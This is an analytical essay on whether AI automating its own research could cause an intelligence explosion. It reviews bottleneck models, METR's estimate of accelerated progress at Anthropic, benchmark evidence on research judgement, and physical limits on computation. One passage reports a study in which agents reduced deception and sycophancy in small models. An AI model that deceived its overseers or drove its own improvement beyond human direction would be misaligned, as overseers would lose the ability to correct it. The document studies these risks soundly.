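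Simple models of the self-improvement loop leave out weak links because they treat researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli's model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work each unit of compute yields on those tasks. If an AI that can already write code starts writing better code with the same compute, that counts as a gain in efficiency rather than capability.

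Greater efficiency by itself eventually stops helping, because the tasks left to people impose a ceiling on research:

ceiling = L × (1 / (1 − α))^(1/(1−σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers, α (alpha) is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ now measures how far plenty of work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks, in unlimited quantities. If σ is 0, research can be at most ten times what the researchers could manage alone, because they can all move to the remaining tenth of the tasks. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. If AI can do only half the tasks, the limit at that same value is about six times.

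Greater capability alone would not be enough for an intelligence explosion either. If AI learned to do more kinds of task but ran no more efficiently, the same chips would have to do more kinds of work. Total research could never exceed what human researchers and the existing AI workforce could do together.

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion therefore requires each doubling of research effort to more than double both the AI labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply and the ceiling set by human tasks.

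The central estimate for the efficiency condition is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. Tadepalli's estimate for capability is 3.45. He starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to extra compute. From the lengths of the tasks in METR's test, he infers that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. After allowing for the growth in research staff, he finds that each doubling of research effort raises the ceiling about elevenfold.

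The capability figure plausibly ranges from 0.60 to 8.22, but it exceeded 1 in 85% of his simulations. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of them. If the model is right, continued high running costs are more likely to prevent an explosion than tasks AI can't do.

That conclusion depends on longer tasks being harder. Choosing a research direction might take an experienced person an afternoon, and AI could still be bad at it long after mastering software projects that take a month. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, as Tadepalli says, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop.

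Some evidence suggests that judgement is the harder part. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes a study that gave AI agents the research questions from papers that human researchers had written but not yet published. Those researchers then graded the agents' work. The agents could do the engineering, but they did very badly at the rest of the research. They didn't respond to feedback or change course when an approach had obviously failed.

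If AI becomes good at only part of the research, it may produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that process becomes, the total compute needed can fall by no more than half. Some improvements also have natural limits. If the code that runs a model uses half of its chips' capacity, better code can at most double the model's speed.

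### Waiting for results

Training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord's calculations show that delays of this length can slow an explosion a great deal, even if each new model is a large improvement. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much the wait would matter, but they suggest two ways to reduce it. A company could keep improving the same model after its main training, for example with better tools or more reinforcement learning. It could also use efficiency gains to train faster. If training became ten times as efficient, a 90-day run would take nine days to reach the same level. But the model would then improve less, because the company can't use the same gain fully for both a shorter run and a better model.

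Some research has to be done in sequence, because the result of one experiment often determines what the next should be. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this problem for the standard model of the loop. The model's exponent λ reduces the benefit of adding researchers, but the reduction may be far too small for a workforce of millions. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would work about 4,000 times as fast and finish a year of research in just over two hours. Few useful experiments would finish in that time. Chan and colleagues note that economists have mostly tested these equations on growth of a few per cent a year, so there is little reason to trust them at such speeds.

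The objection that experiments take time is therefore much stronger against the later stages of an explosion than against the start. A laboratory could speed up tenfold and still have time to run experiments lasting days.

### Data where results are hard to check

Leading models learned much of what they know from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of this text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People can write new examples for AI to learn from, but they may struggle to demonstrate tasks that AI already does better than they do.

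Recent progress in mathematics and programming has relied on a different source of data. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This can produce almost unlimited data, but only where a program can tell whether an answer is right. Salvaggio argues that much of the recent progress comes from this technique, and that this progress doesn't mean models are also acquiring the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

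AI research is partly checkable. An agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the model learns faster, but it is harder to check whether a new line of research will matter in two years. In biology, even a simple question may require a slow and expensive experiment.

An explosion might therefore be narrow. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the loop requires only the abilities that help to improve algorithms. AI could improve quickly at programming, mathematics and the design of its own successors, but much more slowly at medicine or management. Such a system would not be a superintelligence by any of the main definitions, though it might still be very powerful. The imbalance might not last, because a narrow system could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would ease the shortage of data in other fields.

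### Software and hardware together

These objections are strongest if the stock of chips is fixed. But AI might also speed up chip design and manufacture, and profits from AI could pay for more chips. Progress in AI and chipmaking would then help each other.

Suppose that a 1% improvement in software makes software research 0.8% faster and chip research 0.3% faster, and that a 1% improvement in chips makes chip research 0.8% faster and software research 0.3% faster. ("Faster" here means that the technology improves by a larger absolute amount each month.) If only one of them improved, its percentage growth rate would fall, because each 1% improvement would add only 0.8% to its monthly progress. But if both improve by 1%, both kinds of research speed up by 1.1%, so both growth rates rise, which can produce an explosion.

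Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out the general condition for any number of fields, including a second kind of feedback in which higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors made growth infinite within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate didn't change the result, provided that automation advanced fast enough.

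The simulation shows that a small amount of automation outside software can matter a great deal, because it loosens the limits on software progress. It also implies a slower process than a software-only explosion, since factories, power stations and equipment take years to build. The six-year figure is not a forecast of when anything becomes infinite.

In their review, Trammell and Korinek put even more emphasis on the physical economy. They find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would by itself dramatically raise economic growth. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it.

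### Would the wider economy allow it?

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive economic growth, including regulation and bottlenecks in production. It concludes that most are unlikely to be decisive, but that high confidence in explosive growth is also unwarranted. Two other, more general objections would apply even if the equations were right.

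François Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence belongs to a whole system of brain, body, tools and surroundings, so improving the brain alone soon stops helping. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive more than a few days. Few people with exceptionally high IQs make important discoveries, which suggested to Chollet that their circumstances limit them more than their brains do. Most of what people can do depends on language, books and machines that others have developed over thousands of years. On this view, an AI with a better "brain" would still have to wait for the civilisation around it to improve.

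Chollet's argument is a good one against a lone machine that becomes all-powerful by thinking in isolation. It is weaker against AI inside a large company. Such an AI starts with much of what civilisation has written down, and it works in a software environment that it can rebuild. A million copies that share their discoveries are more like a small civilisation than one gifted person. The argument is stronger in fields such as medicine, where progress depends on slow experiments in the physical world.

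The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the other objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt those products. Adoption can go no faster than people and organisations can change. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners first had to reorganise buildings and working methods around it. Genewein and colleagues describe this as the possibility that AI's effects will be profound, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt.

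So far, the figures for most businesses fit this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues. Nine out of ten executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

But the self-improvement loop doesn't depend on most businesses adopting AI. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy even if AI research accelerated sharply inside a few companies. Slow adoption would then affect the loop mainly by limiting revenue, because customers who get little benefit from AI won't pay enough to fund its continued expansion.

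### Chips, power and money

Money could run short because AI companies depend on investors. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but they still fund more of their spending with money raised on investors' expectations than with revenue. If those expectations fell, the companies would have to cut back long before they reached any technical limit. In mid-November 2026, expectations were still high enough for Anthropic to aim for a $1.4 trillion valuation in its initial public offering, as Salvaggio notes.

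Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. This growth requires electricity and sites for data centres, and local opposition can hinder construction. Cunningham and colleagues also report that such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion.

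These limits would do more to slow the growth of compute than to prevent a software explosion. A company that can't afford next year's chips still has this year's, and a software explosion by definition requires no new chips. But a company short of cash might have to rent its chips to customers instead of using them for research. And if experiments have to grow along with frontier models, or if the best new algorithms help only at larger scale, a shortage of new chips would slow software progress too.

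However, Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms together cut the compute cost of a fixed amount of AI work at least fourfold a year, even if nobody spends more on chips. At a fourfold rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. The prices that AI companies charge for a fixed level of performance have fallen even faster, between fivefold and thirteenfold a year, though competition accounts for some of that.

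This would make today's AI abilities cheap and widely available even if the most advanced systems stopped improving, which Genewein and colleagues call "cognitive industrialization". It would also raise the figure of 1.07 in Tadepalli's efficiency condition to about 1.28 if the computation needed for a given task falls threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, rather than 2.5-fold, as in Tadepalli's central estimate.

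This estimate assumes a fixed workload, but the workload may grow. More advanced AI might need much more compute, and in a contest such as cyber-defence, both sides may spend whatever they save on running more AI. A long slump in investment would also slow the research and manufacturing that bring costs down. But even if costs fell much more slowly than estimated, only halving each year, the billion-dollar workload would cost less than a million dollars after ten years.

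## Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

By late 2026, AI was doing a large share of the work at the companies that build it. Progress at one of these companies, Anthropic, seems to have roughly doubled in speed within a year. The companies publish good evidence of AI's share of the work, but the evidence for the doubling comes from one index and from data that few people outside Anthropic have seen. Google DeepMind has reported no such change.

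### How much of the work AI does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Chan and colleagues also cite a more demanding measure from Anthropic. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

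Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes. Suppose engineers used to spend a third of their time writing code, and AI now writes 80% of it without taking any of their time. They save about 27% of their time, so they get about 1.4 times as much done, which is far less than a reader might expect from the 80% figure. The 26% figure can mislead in a similar way, because AI may have taken over the quarter of the work that was easiest or mattered least.

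AI also does work that nobody would otherwise do. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so they didn't advance its research by four years.

Measures of output aren't much better. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Much of the extra code also has to wait for people to review it. In a poll of 130 research staff that March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as without AI. Anthropic thought the true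 figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if AI really sped up labour fourfold, Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI at all and employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post argues that the AI was very unlikely to be worth that much.

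METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used to argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the company's summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. It also pointed out that research could speed up a great deal before AI did all of it, a possibility Anthropic had overlooked in its argument.

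### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A better way to look for a speed-up is to measure whether progress itself has become faster. METR did this at Anthropic's invitation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the project between August and October 2026, interviewed roughly fifteen employees and took no payment. They also had data on training compute, staffing and models that Anthropic hadn't released.

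METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

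The estimate falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the difference. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do.

A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. They tentatively estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times.

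Outsiders can't check that 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

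The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased the result.

### A threshold of two

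The exact size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), it had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that statement with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speedup of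 more than two times plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and saw only the public version, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

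Anthropic had reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress, since rapid progress attracts investors but worries regulators. *Research group* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Altoona Mirror, notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called on the industry to slow down. METR's estimate therefore deserves more weight than Anthropic's own statements, even though much of the evidence is missing.

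### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra first supposes that compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale. If total growth doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to grow three times as fast as before. If efficiency used to supply two-thirds of the growth, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

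Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally and the elasticity of substitution is 1, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up in research, so making research two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help. Cotra's final guess is about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

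The agreement between the two figures, ten and twelve, is weaker evidence than it seems, because staff may overestimate and the calculation depends on the elasticity chosen. With an elasticity of ½ and equal weights, no amount of extra labour alone could make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. If METR is right about AI's part in the acceleration, either a shortage of chips limits research less than the pessimistic estimates imply, or Anthropic has also given its researchers many more chips for experiments.

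### Google DeepMind and the public record

Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up in its own AI development and didn't find a significant one. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…* (2026), the company reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

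A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His claim and the October report could both be true, though they seem to conflict. If ideas get harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace, and AI would then be a major factor in progress that wasn't accelerating. The situation may also have changed after the report. But the report deserves more weight because it gave measurements, while the interview gave only a description.

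Epoch AI's public index offers a check on both companies, since neither runs it. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. At that rate, a five-point gain would take about four months, but this one came roughly two months after GPT-6 Astra's release. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied the record within days.

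This is some evidence of acceleration, but one jump can't establish a new trend. The two-year average doesn't rule out acceleration, since a rise of 10 points in the first year and 18 in the second would also average 14. The public index could also miss a speed-up inside the companies. Mowshowitz argues that you can still explain the data on released models as a single jump with the arrival of Mythos, but the unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

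The choice of tests matters too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version of the index includes more programming and multi-step tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on advanced mathematics. Todd pays more attention to Anthropic's version because programming matters more for starting a feedback loop, but its emphasis on programming may also exaggerate progress in AI as a whole.

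### Good at reaching targets, poor at choosing them

AI is now very good at research tasks with a clear score. Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise, in which it must speed up a program for training a small AI as much as it can. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

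AI has also done well on safety research of this kind. In one project, Anthropic had agents look for ways a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

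A broader study followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is stronger evidence than the earlier project because it covers ten problems and many more people. But researchers could measure all ten failures, so the agents always had feedback on whether an attempt had worked.

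AI does much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would average 50%, and with 92 pairs a guesser would reach 60% about one time in 25. Newer models did no better when Wang (2026) reran the test for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE…*. With so few pairs, Astra's score of slightly below chance probably means only that it couldn't tell which proposals were better.

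Anthropic has more encouraging evidence on a narrower kind of judgement, choosing the next step in a research session. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had already made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models have therefore become better at recognising a wrong turn, but a researcher who followed their advice at every step would often replace a good choice with a worse one.

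How much this weakness matters depends on how research advances. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI could therefore speed up research a great deal even if people always chose the direction. That seems right for a twofold or threefold speed-up but less convincing for a hundredfold one, because people would have to choose among a hundred times as many results, and Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas than they can pursue.

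### What researchers expected

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of the 182 people invited to take part. Most took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from non-profits and other firms. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described much the same path to that automation, in which models first master programming and then move on to research.

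They disagreed about what would happen after that. Researchers at the leading companies tended to find explosive growth more plausible than academics did. Company researchers can see unpublished results, but they have also chosen to work for firms that are betting on rapid progress. The interviews can't show which of these explains the split.

The sample isn't representative either. Participants were recruited through papers and workshops on related subjects and through personal contacts, and six out of every seven people invited didn't take part. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, just before the period in which METR found faster progress. They are useful mainly as a record of what people close to the work expected before there was much to measure.

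Seventeen of the 25 thought that companies or governments would increasingly keep the models most useful for research to themselves, which could make an intelligence explosion harder for outsiders to detect. The most common reason they gave was that releasing the models would help competitors. Others mentioned that chips are scarce, and those serving customers can't be used for research. But ten people pointed out that companies need revenue and have to show investors a product.

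### Which measurement would show an explosion starting?

In an intelligence explosion, the pace of progress has to keep rising, so a single doubling of the pace would not qualify. The most direct test would be to measure how long each successive doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes, counting unreleased models and excluding gains from more chips or staff. If the doublings took eight months, then six, then four and a half, while AI did a growing share of the research, that would be good evidence that an explosion had begun. If they fell from eight months to four and stayed there, AI would have given research a large but one-time speedup.

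METR's figure of 1.9 is not enough to tell these cases apart because it only compares one period with another. Epoch AI has tested for acceleration by fitting several kinds of curve to capability scores, including a straight line with one bend and curves that keep getting steeper. These two kinds look similar shortly after a bend, so telling them apart takes more data.

The companies have most of the data that would help answer this question. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee its actions, and how they divide their compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that the company wants to detect a shift from AI that "collaborates" to AI that "leads",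 for example by deciding the direction of research. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. But the best-known of those figures, the rise from 1% to 26%, covers only five months, and the TASTE results suggest that the remaining work includes some of the hardest to automate.

Chan and colleagues would add the pace of algorithmic progress and what companies spend on people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The spending figures are needed to estimate r, which would show whether a speed-up was likely to feed on itself. For now, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes, the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and even with better data it may be hard to detect an explosion or rule one out in advance.

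Measuring a speedup may also take too long. METR had a year of faster progress to study and unusual access to the company, but its confidence interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and colleagues calculate that research becomes ten times faster about 17 months after AI takes over all of it. Even if their timetable is too short by half, a measurement that needs a year of data would leave little time to act on the result.

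## Do physics or the theory of computation rule it out?

Faster research would matter less if AI were already close to a fundamental limit. There could be a limit on how far a machine can exceed the human brain, or on how much a better mind could achieve, since some things may be impossible to predict or compute at any level of intelligence. Physics allows machines to exceed the brain by an enormous margin. The limits on what intelligence can achieve are more serious, though several of them changed in 2026.

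### How much computation physics allows

The physicist Rolf Landauer found the smallest amount of energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = k_B × T × ln 2

- k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
- T is the temperature in kelvins.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the limit exists because the laws of physics never destroy information. The information in an erased bit moves into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

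The brain runs on about 20 watts. At Landauer's limit, that is enough power for 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. Bostrom estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, and Moravec estimated 10¹⁴. If each operation erased one bit, a machine at the limit could do 70,000 times as many operations as the brain on the same power by Bostrom's estimate, or 70 million times as many by Moravec's. If each operation erased a hundred bits, the machine could still do 700 times as many by Bostrom's estimate.

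Even this limit applies only to steps that lose information, so it is not a strict limit on computing. Turning a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0 loses nothing, because repeating the step undoes it. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle do any computation with reversible steps alone.

Lloyd derived a more fundamental limit from quantum mechanics. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Dividing the energy among more processors makes each one slower and leaves the total unchanged. One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by Einstein's E = mc², which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. This is more than 10³³ times Bostrom's figure for the brain. Such a computer would have to use all the energy in its mass for computation. Nobody knows how to build one, and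 Lloyd warns that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach these limits.

Real chips are nowhere near either limit. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts. The brain is 3,500 times as efficient by Bostrom's estimate of its computation, but only three or four times as efficient by Moravec's. However, a machine can use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A gigawatt would power 50 million brains, or enough H100s for 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second, ignoring cooling and other equipment. A 20-watt brain working exactly at Landauer's limit could erase at most about five times that many bits a second. So even if the estimates of the brain's computation are far too low, a lack of computing power alone probably won't keep machines below the human level.

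Chips are also much faster than brains. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while the transistors in a chip switch billions of times. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross the brain. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels about 300 kilometres. A machine spread over several cities could therefore send signals between its parts as quickly as they cross a brain. The brain partly makes up for its slowness by using billions of neurons at once, but a machine can also run many operations in parallel.

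Genewein and colleagues list other advantages that grow with computing power. An AI can read several books in seconds, and identical copies can pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. They also mention a possible disadvantage, suggested by Neil Lawrence. People can communicate only slowly, which forces them to form compact ideas about the world and about one another. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data might never need to develop such ideas. Training on human writing seems to give models many of these ideas, though it is unclear whether this is enough. Genewein and colleagues still think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if many AIs work together.

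### The case that machines cannot match minds

Enough computing power doesn't guarantee that anyone can write the right program. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that nobody ever will. Saba (2022), reviewing their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, calls their case perhaps the strongest ever made against human-level AI.

Landgrebe and Smith argue in their book that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that no one can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer. They call a system complex if its parts and the ways they interact keep changing, its behaviour depends on its surroundings, and it never settles into equilibrium. They accept that the mind is entirely physical. But computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical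 models, so they argue that a faster computer wouldn't make up for the lack of an adequate model.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base the argument on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a bet that multiplies a gambler's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many gamblers, money grows by 5% a round. But a typical gambler wins about as often as they lose, and one win and one loss multiply their money by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. Almost everyone therefore ends up losing nearly all their money, even though the average rises.

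They argue that machine learning has a similar problem. Good results in training guarantee good results later only if the training data and the later data come from the same unchanging process. People and their surroundings keep changing, so the guarantee never holds.

One reply is that the brain is a physical system, so a sufficiently powerful computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that someone would first have to measure the state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, and that even a perfect simulation of one brain would not predict the changing world around it. But they concede that a complex system is computable once its equations and starting state are known, and object only that nobody can obtain these. Their argument is therefore about what people can find out, and physics doesn't rule the machine out.

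Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that they show at most that current mathematics can't provide the needed model, and don't prove that a new kind of model is impossible. He also doubts that AI needs a perfect model. A self-driving car only needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, who aren't perfect either.

Simon (2023) turns this into a dilemma. If people can cope with complex systems such as hurricanes, they do it with rough approximations, the best of which are computer models. If they can't, a machine doesn't need to do so to match them. Simon also distinguishes copying a particular system from making another of the same kind. Nobody can predict exactly where a given hurricane will reach land, but researchers can build models that behave like hurricanes in general. Similarly, an AI would need human-level intelligence but wouldn't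 have to reproduce any particular person's brain.

These replies seem to me decisive against the claim of impossibility, but they don't show that current methods will succeed.

Events have also gone against some of Landgrebe and Smith's predictions. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) based its case on the claim that no mathematical model could capture human dialogue. Language models now converse on almost any subject, although Landgrebe and Smith regard them as only partial models of language. Their paper dated 9 October 2026 predicted that machines would not cope with material absent from their training. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic released AI-generated refutations of a conjecture that had stood since 1999. The models could not have memorised a refutation from their training data, because nobody had written one.

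This also answers part of Landgrebe and Smith's complaint about test scores. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from a well-known programming test, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of them and signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training. A new proof doesn't have that weakness. But mathematics has fixed rules, and they could reply that running a business or negotiating a treaty does not. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about such work.

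### Why chaos limits prediction

Suppose that a machine does far exceed the brain. It still couldn't predict everything, because in many systems small errors grow exponentially. Mathematicians call such systems chaotic. If errors grow at a steady rate, a forecast stays useful for

t = (1/g) × ln(M/ε)

- g is the rate at which errors grow.
- ε (epsilon) is the error in the first measurement.
- M is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful.

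Making the initial measurement ten times as precise lengthens the forecast by ln 10 / g, where g is the exponential growth rate of the errors, however precise the measurement already was. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, each tenfold gain in precision adds about 6.6 days. Measurements a million times as precise would add only about 40 days.

The real atmosphere is harder to predict, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Each further gain in precision therefore extends the forecast by less than the last, and the usual estimate is that detailed forecasts can't reach much beyond two weeks. Thorstad noted that weather forecasts have improved much more slowly than computers, and chaos may help explain why.

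Even where chaos limits prediction, greater intelligence could help a machine choose better measurements and use them better. The machine could also rely less on prediction by correcting errors as they arise, as a sailor keeps a boat on course without forecasting every wave. A machine that reacts faster can correct more often. Chaos limits people too, so it doesn't remove whatever advantage a machine has over them.

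### Why hard problems stay hard

Some problems have a definite answer that takes an impractical amount of work to find. The standard example is 3-SAT. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, explains it with switches. Each rule on a list names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The problem is to decide whether the switches can be set to satisfy every rule at once.

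A set of n on-off switches has 2ⁿ settings. Ten switches have about a thousand, and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If a computer tries every setting, making it a thousand times faster lets it handle only ten more switches in the same time. A more intelligent machine would look for a better method, so the limit depends on how good the best possible method is. A proof that every method is slow would apply to a superintelligence as much as to a person.

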